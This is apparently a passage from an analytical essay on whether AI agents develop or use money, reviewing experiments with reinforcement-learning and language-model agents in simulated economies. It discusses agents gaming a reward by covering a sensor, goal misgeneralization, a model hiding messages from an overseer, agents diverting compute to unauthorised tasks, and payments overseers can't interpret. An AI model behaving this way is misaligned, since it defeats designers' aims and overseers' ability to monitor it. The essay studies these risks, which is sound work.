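Conservation ties the agents' profits to the reward the designer wrote, which may differ from what the designer wanted. Suppose the designer wants a clean floor and pays 10 when a sensor detects no dirt. If A fetches a cloth, B carries it to the sensor and C covers the sensor with it, their profits are again 3, 3 and 2. Every payment is legitimate, and A and B learn from the prices to help cover the sensor, just as they would have learned to help clean the floor.

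An experiment by Chang and colleagues shows how closely such an economy follows its reward. They trained agents to open a door and reach a green goal by choosing among ready-made skills, then moved the reward to a blue goal. The economy adapted much faster than a single learner choosing among the same skills. This speed is useful if the new reward is right, but the economy would probably adapt just as readily to a mistaken one.

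The guarantee also covers only the money in the designer's ledger. If B helps A now in return for a promise of help later, and other agents begin to accept that promise as payment, such promises can multiply while the ledger still balances. A currency that agents develop themselves is not bound by either of Baum's rules unless the designer finds a way to impose them.

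## Do language-model agents create money when none is given to them?

No published experiment seems to show language-model agents creating a currency, even though their models have learned from a vast amount of text about money. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. To turn one into an agent, a program describes a situation to it in words, asks for its next action and carries that action out. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed during the experiment, according to *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026). An agent's behavior then changes only because the program adds a record of earlier events to the text it gives the model.

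This makes the agents more like the inmates of the prisoner-of-war camp than the farmers in the Fruit Market. If they adopted a currency, they would show only that they can coordinate, by settling on one object and accepting it before they can be sure that others will. We can learn more from a failure here than from one by the earlier learners, because we can't blame it on ignorance of money.

The agents can also discuss the problem, and one could propose that everyone accept blue shells. This is more direct than the process Menger described, in which traders arrived at money without any agreement. Shells adopted this way would still be an emergent currency. The dependence test would also work, because an agent with fixed weights can stop accepting shells after reading in its prompt that others refuse them.

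### Gems in Minecraft

The best-known claim that language-model agents created their own money comes from Project Sid, in which the company Altera put up to about 1,000 agents into Minecraft. According to Tom's Guide's *A company gave 1,000 AI agents access to Minecraft*, the agents "even set up gems as a common currency". CryptoSlate attributes a similar claim to Altera.

Altera's own accounts of the project don't document agents using gems as a currency. Its short introduction, *What is Project Sid?*, lists trading and the economy among the subjects it explored but doesn't mention a currency. The results in its technical report, *Project Sid* (2024), concern jobs, taxes, the spread of ideas and religion. To assess the claim, we would need to know which agents accepted gems, what they gave in return and whether they spent the gems later.

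The tax experiment shows how a government could give gems value. A written law required 25 agents to put about 20% of their possessions in a community chest, and they did. After three anti-tax agents influenced them to vote for a lower rate, payments fell to about 9%. The agents paid in whatever items they had. If the law had required payment in gems, they would have wanted gems even if no other agent accepted them, and the gems would have been a supplied currency.

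The technical report also acknowledges that agents trained on human knowledge can't simulate the emergence of fiat economies from nothing. Such agents can't discover money, because they already know about it, but they could still succeed or fail at agreeing on a particular currency. Gems would be an easy choice, though, because computer-controlled villagers in ordinary Minecraft already trade in emeralds, and the models were probably trained on plenty of text about the game.

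### One good each

A more direct test comes from Krishnan and Imas, in *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, an essay with a code repository. It isn't a reviewed paper, and nobody seems to have published a replication. Their economy has as many goods as agents. Each agent starts with its own good, wants a different one and takes one action per round. It succeeds if it gets the good it wants. Krishnan and Imas compared four ways of organizing trade:

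| What the agents had | Result |
|---|---|
| Barter only | Worked in very small groups, but success fell below 50% by 8 to 12 agents |
| A central planner | Slightly better |
| IOUs | Some trades, but the IOUs didn't become money |
| Money and a central exchange | Every agent got what it wanted |

Krishnan and Imas attribute the failure of barter to the number of possible pairs, which grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Two agents form one pair, 8 form 28 and 12 form 66. But even when an agent finds another that has what it wants, the two often can't barter. If each agent's want is random, the second agent wants what the first has only one time in seven among 8 agents, and one time in eleven among 12. Some agents would have to take up indirect exchange for the success rate to be much higher. As in the Fruit Market, the share of goods taken for resale would be better evidence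 of money than the overall success rate.

The planner's poor result is odd. Everyone succeeded on the exchange, so if the goods were the same in each condition, there was enough of every good to go around. A planner that knew what all 8 agents had and wanted could have used eight instructions, and no prices, to tell each one whom to give its good to. The failure was therefore probably in making the plan or carrying it out. The result doesn't establish Krishnan and Imas's conclusion that "a hierarchy without a numeraire just isn't enough".

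### Why the IOUs didn't circulate

An IOU could have worked as money in this economy. Agents could have passed it along until it reached one that wanted the promised good, much as they could with a grower's promise of apples in the triangle.

But this is difficult with one good for each agent. At first, a promise is no easier to pass on than the good it promises, and no agent's promise is the obvious one for everyone to accept. Each agent also wants only one good, and once it has that, it has nothing left to buy with an IOU. The triangle of growers, bakers and cheesemakers is an easier setting because everyone there keeps buying and selling.

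The models apparently knew that money would help, since Krishnan and Imas write that they recognized in conversation that turning IOUs into money would be smart. A reader asked whether the agents had proposed the idea and been refused, had dropped it themselves, or had run into trouble when passing an IOU to a third agent. Someone, apparently Krishnan, replied that "they never made the leap" and would have needed explicit instructions to use money. This suggests that the agents hardly tried. Counting how often agents offered somebody else's IOU as payment, and how often other agents refused it, would give a clearer answer.

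Krishnan later suggested a more general reason in *Homo Agenticus* (2026). He describes language-model agents as "autarkic by default", meaning that they tend to finish a job alone rather than trade, negotiate or wait. He also finds them rule-abiding to the point of passivity. Passivity seems more relevant here, since none of these agents could reach its goal by working alone.

The essay also says that humans, unlike the agents, have a natural instinct to turn IOUs into money. But in Nioche and colleagues' experiment, human subjects failed to settle on a medium of exchange among four goods. No people played the game with IOUs, so we can't tell whether they would have done better than the agents.

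### Money or the marketplace?

The last condition added money and an exchange at the same time, so we can't tell how much money contributed to the perfect score. A central exchange removes much of the search problem, because an agent can post an offer instead of looking for a partner. In a double auction, a common format, buyers post bids and sellers post offers. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), which tests language models in such auctions, notes that human traders reach efficient outcomes in them. The market format can therefore make a large difference.

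An exchange may also protect agents from cheating. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, note that self-interested agents tend to defect until the gains from trade collapse. They study what formal mechanisms would keep a market stable among 18 language-model agents that make complementary products. Money alone wouldn't stop a seller from taking payment and keeping the goods, but an exchange can, by completing both sides of a trade at once, as the Fruit Market did.

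Two further conditions would separate the effects:

- *An exchange without money.* Agents report what they have and want. The program looks for loops, such as three agents who each want the next one's good, and carries out all the trades in a loop together.
- *Money without an exchange.* Agents still have to find partners one at a time, but they can pay with tokens.

Without money, the exchange would probably succeed every time if everyone's wants were compatible. The setting with money but no exchange is closer to monetary theory, because agents have to decide whether to give up a good for a token that others may refuse.

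In the run with 8 agents, the exchange handled 23 incoming and 23 outgoing messages, and prices never changed. Prices therefore did little to balance supply and demand, though money could still let an agent sell to one partner and buy from another. The currency was also supplied to the agents, like the gold in Neural MMO. Agents don't always spend the money they are given. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026), they mostly hoarded it.

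### A balance that keeps agents alive

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested what happens to a supplied number when it stops being useful, using groups of six agents that ran on energy. Each agent started with 38 units and used 3 a day, plus 0.08 for each call to its language model. At the average rate of calls, an agent that gained no energy would last about eight days. In most of these worlds, an agent whose energy reached zero dropped out permanently.

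Agents could earn energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles. Three puzzles were available each day, with rewards of 14, 22 and 34. Agents could also send messages, hold elections and transfer energy to one another. In half of the 12 main worlds, the election winner decided who could work on the puzzles. In the other half, the program assigned the work at random.

The agents in the main worlds made 86 transfers, averaging about 1.6 units of energy each. Thirty-four went to agents that couldn't have covered their next daily charge, and 30 of those recipients survived it. Zhang and Shang also count 18 loans in these worlds, each of which had to include a message about a debt and a repayment within a day. They have no category for buying something with energy, so these figures don't show that energy served as a means of payment. Even if it did, it would fail the test of acceptance without use,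 since an agent should accept energy that keeps it alive even if it can never pass it on.

Zhang and Shang ran one other world without any puzzles. Its agents sent 83 messages and held elections but transferred nothing. Zhang and Shang conclude that balances, communication and the ability to make transfers are not enough without productive work, though they don't claim that adding work is always enough.

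One world is weak evidence for this. Two of the 12 main worlds also had no transfers, so even if puzzles made no difference, a single world would have roughly a one-in-six chance of having none. The agents without puzzles also had little reason to help one another. All six stopped because they used up a separate quota of model calls while they still had energy, so none needed rescuing. They started out identical and had no products to trade.

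### The same balance without a use

Zhang and Shang then made energy purely symbolic in four worlds. Agents could still see and transfer their balances, but running out no longer had any effect. This made energy much more like the blue shells, because it was now a transferable number with no use of its own. Agents might have wanted to buy votes or access to work with it.

Agents made only one transfer when energy didn't matter, compared with 41 in four matched worlds where it did. Transfers that kept another agent going fell from 12 to zero, as we would expect when nobody could run out of energy. Agents still traded votes for access to work. They completed five such deals, compared with two in the matched worlds, and made 36 promises of access, compared with nine.

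A transferable number therefore doesn't become money just because agents have a ledger and understand payment. But the agents may not have needed money. A candidate who controls the work wants votes, and a voter wants work, so they have a double coincidence of wants. With only six agents, it's also fairly easy to remember who owes whom a favor.

Agents did not clearly switch from trading energy to trading votes, because the two changes happened in different groups. Energy transfers fell by 40, and the totals for each model imply that 39 of those were lost in the two worlds with GPT agents. All five vote trades were in the two worlds with DeepSeek agents, which had made at most two transfers even when energy mattered. Agents in the symbolic worlds also had more time to make deals, since they all lasted the full 25 days, compared with an average of about 11 days in the 12 main worlds.

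In the symbolic worlds, agents' work earned them only a number that had no use, yet they held 89 contested elections for the power to assign it. They may have treated the number as a score, or treated solving the puzzles as their job. If they wanted a high score, they would accept any units offered but have little reason to spend them. An experimenter who checked only whether agents accepted the units could therefore mistake a score for money.

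### Checking promises against the ledger

Language-model agents can describe loans, sales and currencies that don't exist, so Zhang and Shang compared 3,954 agent messages with the program's records. A search based only on wording found 169 possible promises, but these included requests and hypothetical remarks as well as real commitments. Stricter rules reduced the count to 54.

A message counted as a promise of access only if it identified the candidate, the recipient, the work and the election. A promise counted as broken only if the candidate won, controlled the assignments, filled them and left out the recipient, even though the recipient had met every condition. Under these rules, agents kept 15 promises and broke two. Most of the other promises were neither kept nor broken, for example because the candidate lost.

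In one case, an agent asked another for its vote and promised it one of the day's three places. It won the election and gave the places to three other agents. It later admitted breaking its promise to the agent it had left out.

An exchange counted as a vote trade only if four events happened in order: a conditional request, the vote, the candidate's victory and the promised assignment. A similar rule could test a claim that gems served as money. The records would have to show a buyer giving a gem for goods and the seller later spending that gem.

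Even a perfect sequence of events can't prove that the promise caused the vote, because the voter might have chosen that candidate anyway. The record of shells and loaves had the same problem. Zhang and Shang's comparison of the two kinds of election provides a little evidence. Agents made ten promises and completed three vote trades when the winner controlled the work, but made no promises or trades when it didn't. They seem to have traded access only when the office could provide it. An experimenter could test whether votes depended on the promises by deleting some promises before they reached the voters.

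### Agreeing on a name

Language-model agents can coordinate without help when the task is simple enough. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random to play a naming game. Each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters, and both got 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. The agents could see their last five encounters in their prompts but weren't told that they belonged to a population.

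In every population, the agents settled on one letter. Agents based on three of the four models did so by about round 15, while those based on Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed.

A version with two letters, Q and M, helps explain how agents reach agreement. In tests of one model, Llama 3.1, an agent whose first choice matched its partner's almost always repeated it. After a mismatch, it switched to the partner's letter 97% of the time. This rule alone can't produce agreement, because two mismatched agents would swap letters, leaving the population as divided as before. The share of agents using each letter changes only when longer histories make some agents less willing to switch.

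The model also began to treat the letters differently. An agent that had matched on M and then met a partner using Q stayed with M 16% of the time, while an agent with the reverse history stayed with Q only 6% of the time. The model's first choices had shown no clear preference, but populations of its agents tended to settle on M. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias.

They then added agents that always chose the less popular letter, to see how many it would take to convert everyone else. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and on which letter the population already used. Some Llama 3.1 groups that had agreed on the weaker letter abandoned it even without these added agents.

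### Why money is harder to agree on

A letter costs nothing to use, and an agent in the naming game has to choose one. If a fraction $p$ of partners choose a particular letter, an agent that chooses it can expect

$$100p - 50(1-p) = 150p - 50$$

When all ten letters are equally common, the agent's expected payoff is −35 whichever letter it picks, so it may as well choose whatever its recent partners have chosen.

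Every agent in the naming game takes part from the start. If agents could instead stay silent and get zero, they would do better to stay silent until more than a third of their partners used the same letter. If they all did so, no letter would ever become common. Traders always have this option, because they can refuse a token and keep their goods. In the small model of a single token, money becomes worth accepting only above the tipping point.

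Money also benefits the buyer before the seller. Both agents gain at once when two letters match, whereas a seller who accepts a token gives up its product and has to wait to benefit, while the buyer gets something useful immediately. *Origin of Money* describes acceptance as growing when repeated successful trades reinforce agents' beliefs. But the first sellers have no such trades to learn from, and they bear the loss if the token proves worthless.

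A short memory makes this worse. In the small model, a trader that can expect half of sellers to accept its token still needs about six periods on average to spend it. An agent that remembers only its last five encounters would often forget why it has the token before it could spend it. It would also learn less from failure than an agent in the naming game, where a mismatch reveals what the partner chose. A refusal doesn't reveal what the partner would accept instead.

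### Did the agents already know the answer?

Even the naming result is disputed. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may be reproducing material about such games from their training data. They described the setup ten times to each of 14 models and asked what it resembled, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most models recognized a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but fewer predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the program keeps only the last matching name after a success, which they say makes repetition trivial.

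Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models didn't recognize the population problem. In five tests of each model, every response described the game as having two players. Repeating the first successful letter works well with a single partner, but in a population it could leave different pairs committed to different letters. They also argue that the models couldn't have learned from their training data which letter would win, and that agents following a memorized script would not have given up an established letter, as these agents did, when a minority kept choosing another.

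This reply is fairly convincing for letters but applies only partly to money. Economics texts explain that traders use money and often name the object, such as gold or coins. If a population of agents chose gems in every run, they could be following their training text. If different populations settled on different, equally unfamiliar shells, the training text could explain why the agents used a currency at all, but not how each population agreed on its particular shell.

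## Would an emergent currency keep serving the designer's aims?

There seems to be no documented case of an emergent currency among learning agents causing harm. This is only mildly reassuring, because there are hardly any emergent currencies to examine. The arguments for worrying rely on related evidence from single agents that hoard useful objects, populations that agree on conventions, and agents that use money a designer gave them.

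Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warned that a group of agents could pursue goals that none of its members has. They called this speculative and knew of no such case among advanced AI agents. Groups of agents have since done damage. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but as an example of one firm's agents harming another firm, not of a group forming its own goals. The paper does not mention a currency.

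### A token that becomes a goal

A shell is useful only for what it buys, but a learner stores its worth as an estimate, and the estimate can outlast the facts behind it. Suppose a baker has learned that a shell is worth $V$, and then every seller stops taking shells. If the baker goes on holding one, ordinary temporal-difference learning gives

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,[\,0 + \gamma V - V\,] = V\,[\,1 - \alpha(1-\gamma)\,]$$

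The baker gets nothing this period, but it still expects the shell to be worth $V$ in the next one. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95, its estimate of the shell's value falls by 0.5% a period and takes about 138 periods to halve. If the shell had vanished after each failed purchase, seven failures would have halved the estimate. If the designer has stopped training, the estimate never falls.

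Goal misgeneralization would be worse than slow correction. It occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what the designer rewarded. This can happen with a token only if having more tokens is correlated with getting more reward during training, so that "gather shells" works as well as "get food", and something later breaks that link, such as a surplus of shells or a shortage of bread.

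*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this failure with an object a little like a coin. An agent moved through a maze of keys and chests. It was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key, but not for collecting keys. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. But in the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, even though half of them were useless and fetching them delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen.

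*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar result with shields. Agents gathered apples in a world with monsters, and a monster that hit a shielded agent destroyed both itself and the shield. In longer episodes, an agent trained only on 25-step episodes picked up more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

Nobody seems to have run such a test with a traded token. Langosco and colleagues studied single agents and say that systems of several agents don't fit naturally into their definition. Trade could reduce the problem because a seller, unlike a chest, can refuse a shell, which would give the agent evidence that something had changed. But trade could also make the problem worse. If every baker overvalues shells, every baker will accept them, so shells will buy bread and no agent will see evidence of its mistake.

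The best reply is that more varied training often fixes the problem. In CoinRun, another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In the shield game, an agent trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include situations with no monsters, behaved almost like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

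But the training environments have to vary in the right way. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, it kept heading for the corner until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why training on some levels of the key game helps so little. An agent that pursues keys for their own sake behaves much like one that pursues only chests when a level has 3 keys and 10 chests, but the two usually behave differently when it has 10 keys and 3 chests. A designer would have to think of including markets in which tokens buy very little, and do so before the currency existed.

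People also worry that agents will seek money simply because it is useful. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) notes that money helps with nearly any goal, and that an AI may come to value such a means as a goal in itself. This is a warning, not a reported case. An agent that wants money only as a means has no reason to hoard it once it buys nothing, but one that values money for itself might keep hoarding it.

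### Stuck with the wrong money

Suppose everyone in a market pays with shells, which are costly to store, while beads that cost nothing to store go unused. Everyone would be better off if they all switched to beads, but nobody starts because no seller would accept them. Agents can get stuck in this way whenever several stable patterns exist, learning can lead to an inferior one, and no agent gains by leaving it alone. Monetary theory describes many such patterns, including one in which nobody accepts any token.

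Examples of learners in this trap are harder to find. The 1990 agents that failed to speculate missed a gain, but any one of them could have taken it alone. Flint Ashery and colleagues found a collective bias in their naming game that persisted when they changed the prompt and the labels, but didn't appear when they tested agents alone. A designer therefore can't predict which token a population will choose by questioning its agents individually. But all the names in that game were equally good, so the experiment doesn't show agents settling for something worse.

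Two good conventions can also clash. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one language model on American driving rules, where drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, where they pull over to the left. Pairs of these models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. Two populations that had settled on different currencies might have similar trouble trading. But because the researchers taught the models these conventions, the result shows the harm a mismatch can do, not how likely one is.

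A pattern that suits the agents can still be bad for the designer. Hammond and colleagues describe German petrol stations that began using adaptive pricing software in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% in markets with at least two. They think this strongly suggests that the programs had learned to keep prices high at the customers' expense. This case involved no new currency, but a shared means of payment might help sellers collude, because one seller could pay another not to undercut it.

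Market pressure may not keep agents working toward the designer's aims. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* models agents that divide computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a score they care about. The more capacity they divert, the more likely a loss that hits all firms becomes, and the loss hurts income from useful work more than it hurts the score. This can make diversion self-reinforcing. Suppose useful work pays 10, or 5 if the loss occurs, while the score is worth 8 either way. Agents that expect the loss with probability 0.1 value useful work at 9.5 and do it. Agents that expect it with probability 0.6 value useful work at 7, so they pursue the score, which makes the loss more likely. An emergent token could have the same effect as the score if it kept its value while the designer's output fell.

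The designer can address all this fairly well by intervening. Where acceptance has a tipping point, the designer needs to convert only part of the population. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that a committed minority could overturn an established name, though the share needed varied enormously. Hammond and colleagues also cite reinforcement learning agents that switched conventions when coordination required it, even when this somewhat hindered their own objectives.

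Keeping the better pattern may require enforcement. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) examines which written principles would keep a population of language-model agents aligned with human aims as the population drifts, by analogy with people who enforce altruism within their group. In its simulations, the agents grow hops and barley and must trade them to make beer. The results only partly support the paper's theory.

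### Money that stops moving

Hoarded money doesn't pay anyone to produce goods. If agents accept money more readily than they spend it, or if a few agents end up with most of it, trades that would help everyone don't happen. The most detailed evidence comes from Regmi and colleagues at the company Karela Technologies. They supplied the money, in Nepalese rupees, so their agents didn't need to discover a currency.

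Regmi and colleagues simulate 100 language-model agents in the Lakeside district of Pokhara, with 762 businesses. Agents can work shifts, buy food and pay one another, and some own businesses and can set prices and wages. Each step is one hour, and most runs last 336 steps, or two weeks. The researchers accepted 91 runs.

They call their main result the effect of a twelvefold demand shock, but it compares separate runs, some with 0.5 tourists arriving an hour and others with 6:

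| | 0.5 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue, rupees | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid to agents | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | no clear change |

The businesses received the tourists' money but didn't pass it on. Wages didn't change, so they fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Excluding tourist spending, revenue is about 200,000 rupees in both cases, so the agents' own spending apparently didn't change either. By definition, the rises in the number of active businesses and in revenue per business multiply to the rise in total revenue. Regmi and colleagues stress this relationship, but it doesn't explain why wages didn't change.

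A simpler explanation is that owners rarely used the controls. Agents changed a price about 18 times in a run of some 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the menus were sticky by design. They also say that reminding owners they could raise wages might restore the link, but they didn't test this.

The cash transfer gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents after the first day, and the other 80 agents in the same run served as the comparison group. After 311 more steps, the recipients still held 96.7% of the extra money. They had spent about 200 rupees more than the others, a difference that could easily be chance. People typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

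This is the strongest part of the study because the recipients were chosen at random, but "hoarding" may be too harsh a word for what they did. The other agents spent about 1,900 rupees each in the same 13 days, so the grant was worth roughly five weeks of ordinary spending. Food is also the only thing the paper clearly shows agents buying, and a richer agent has little reason to eat more.

Inequality among the agents fell slightly, although tourist money accumulated in the businesses. The richest tenth held 58% of the wealth after two weeks and 51% at the end of the single run that lasted 26 weeks. Agents' wealth rankings barely changed over two weeks, with a correlation of 0.964 between starting and final wealth, but changed more over 26 weeks, with a correlation of 0.752.

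The economy depended heavily on which language model ran the agents. When Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b, median wealth fell by 23%, the share of agents moving between wealth groups rose by 62%, and failed economic actions more than doubled. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, though the researchers tested this in only six pairs of runs. The new model also needed different technical settings and sometimes produced unusable output, so its economy may have differed partly because its agents made more errors. The researchers never repeated the cash transfer with the new model, so the tendency to save windfalls could be specific to Qwen3.8-27B.

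Another reason not to apply these results to an emergent currency is how such a currency forms. Agents learn to accept a token because tokens they accepted earlier bought something, so a population that never spent its tokens would be unlikely to have started using them as money. The danger would come later, if agents that once spent freely began to hoard their tokens, perhaps because they had come to value them for their own sake.

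A designer could discourage this by charging agents for holding tokens. But the charge makes the currency more fragile. In the small model of a single token, a charge of $s$ per period raises the acceptance rate needed to

$$a \;\ge\; \frac{c\,(1-b)+s}{b\,m\,(u-c)}$$

With the earlier numbers and a discount factor of 0.95, the threshold is 10.5% without a charge, 16% with a charge of 0.1 and 37% with a charge of 0.5.

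Unequal ability is more likely to concentrate wealth. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) cite early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals. They fear a loop in which wealthier users buy better agents and so become wealthier still. They propose giving each user's agent the same amount of a special currency and auctioning shared resources, such as computing time. The aim is for no user to prefer another's purchases and leftover money to their own. They concede that a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly. Control over scarce work, which Zhang and Shang's agents competed for in elections, can also become concentrated among a few agents even when money doesn't.

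### A number that overseers can't read

A designer who supplies a currency knows what it is for, but the agents' behaviour determines what an emergent currency means, and no document records that meaning. A balance of 40 might be spending power, a debt, or a claim on a future favour. If overseers can't tell which, they can't tell whether a payment is a wage or a bribe.

Hammond and colleagues warn that agents may develop symbols with no predefined meaning, or hide messages in ordinary text. In one study they describe, a language model had to hide a secret from an equally capable overseer while letting another model recover it. Without special training, GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, and success rose when the two models shared knowledge that the overseer lacked. Newer models may well do better.

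Looking inside the agent may not show whether the currency still serves the designer's aims. In CoinRun, one network estimated how good each situation was and another chose the actions. The estimate was highest at the wall where the level ended, but when Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases. An overseer who read an agent's estimate of what shells are worth might likewise misjudge what the agent would do to get them.

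Money should be easier to interpret than a private language. It needs fairly stable prices to work as a unit of account, and the agents who trade all know those prices. An overseer who sees that a loaf costs two shells and a cheese four has learned most of what a shell means. Hidden payments are also harder to arrange than hidden messages, because a payment, unlike a message, must reduce the sender's balance. Agents paying in secret would need some way to stop one another from spending the same IOU twice. Payments are hard to interpret when they buy things overseers can't see, such as a vote or a promise to look away.

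### What a common unit makes easier

The same features give designers a reason to welcome a common currency. An auditor looking for unfair or suspicious trades can check for prices far from the usual one, instead of judging a separate ratio for every pair of goods. A designer can also take 1% of every payment, cap what an agent may spend in a day, or freeze a balance. Under barter, even a 1% tax would require someone to value the goods and favours in each trade.

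In Regmi and colleagues' town, the change in every agent's balance exactly matched the sum of its recorded transactions in all 91 runs. Wages and sales were in the same unit, so the researchers could see that workers' share of revenue had collapsed. The same collapse could happen in an economy of swaps and favours without anybody being able to measure it.

Financial regulators rely on prices in a common unit too. Hammond and colleagues mention automatic trading halts when prices move too sharply, and changes to the smallest permitted price step that can make collusion harder. Tomašev and colleagues propose tamper-proof ledgers and three levels of oversight. Automated monitors would flag suspicious activity, other automated systems could place temporary holds on accounts, and people would review the hardest cases.

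These benefits depend on the designer being able to observe payments. The designer can observe shells in a simulated world, because the program moves every one of them, but not promises made inside messages. Conservation of money in the official ledger wouldn't limit those promises, and a heavy tax on shells might even drive agents toward them. The case for a common unit is therefore strong when the environment records transfers, but much weaker when agents can invent payments it doesn't record.

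### Designed or spontaneous, sealed or open

How much any of this matters to people depends on what the agents' economy connects to. Tomašev and colleagues, all of them at Google DeepMind, classify such economies by whether someone designed them and by how far events inside can affect the human economy outside. Their two distinctions give four cases, here with an example of each:

| | Sealed | Open to human markets |
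|---|---|---|
| Designed | A simulated market such as the Fruit Market | Agents use a special currency that owners can exchange for ordinary money under supervision |
| Spontaneous | Agents trade mostly with one another because dealing with people is impractical | Agents buy and sell in existing markets |

A spontaneous economy can form without an emergent currency, since its agents may use dollars. An emergent currency could also arise in a designed and sealed simulation, for example if agents began using shells as money. If those agents hoard shells or get stuck with a bad token, the harm stays in the experiment unless someone deploys the trained agents elsewhere.

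Tomašev and colleagues think we are heading by default for a spontaneous, open economy. Their main cautionary example is the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that automated trading is thought to have caused. Agents that deal with one another faster than people can react might cause something similar, and in an open economy the losses would spread.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that currencies made for agents could form a partial barrier between the agent economy and the human one, with people overseeing exchanges into ordinary money. Separate currencies for separate communities or goals might also keep a failure from spreading. Designers would supply all of these currencies, and nobody has shown that the barrier would hold. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a completely sealed economy would be useless, so the barrier must let some exchanges through, which is an obvious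 weakness. Agents might also settle on a different token, which controls on exchanging the official currency wouldn't cover.

Their other recommendations don't depend on the choice of currency. They want laws that can hold a coordinated group of agents accountable as a single body, open standards for communication between agents, and stronger support for workers whom agents displace. They also want supervised trials on limited tasks, such as running a university campus's energy grid.

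An open economy would be hard to close. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single actor decides how open it is, so closing it would take collective action. A company that isolated its agents would lose business to companies that didn't. Withdrawing a token that agents in open markets had already adopted would be even harder, because everyone who held it would be worse off.
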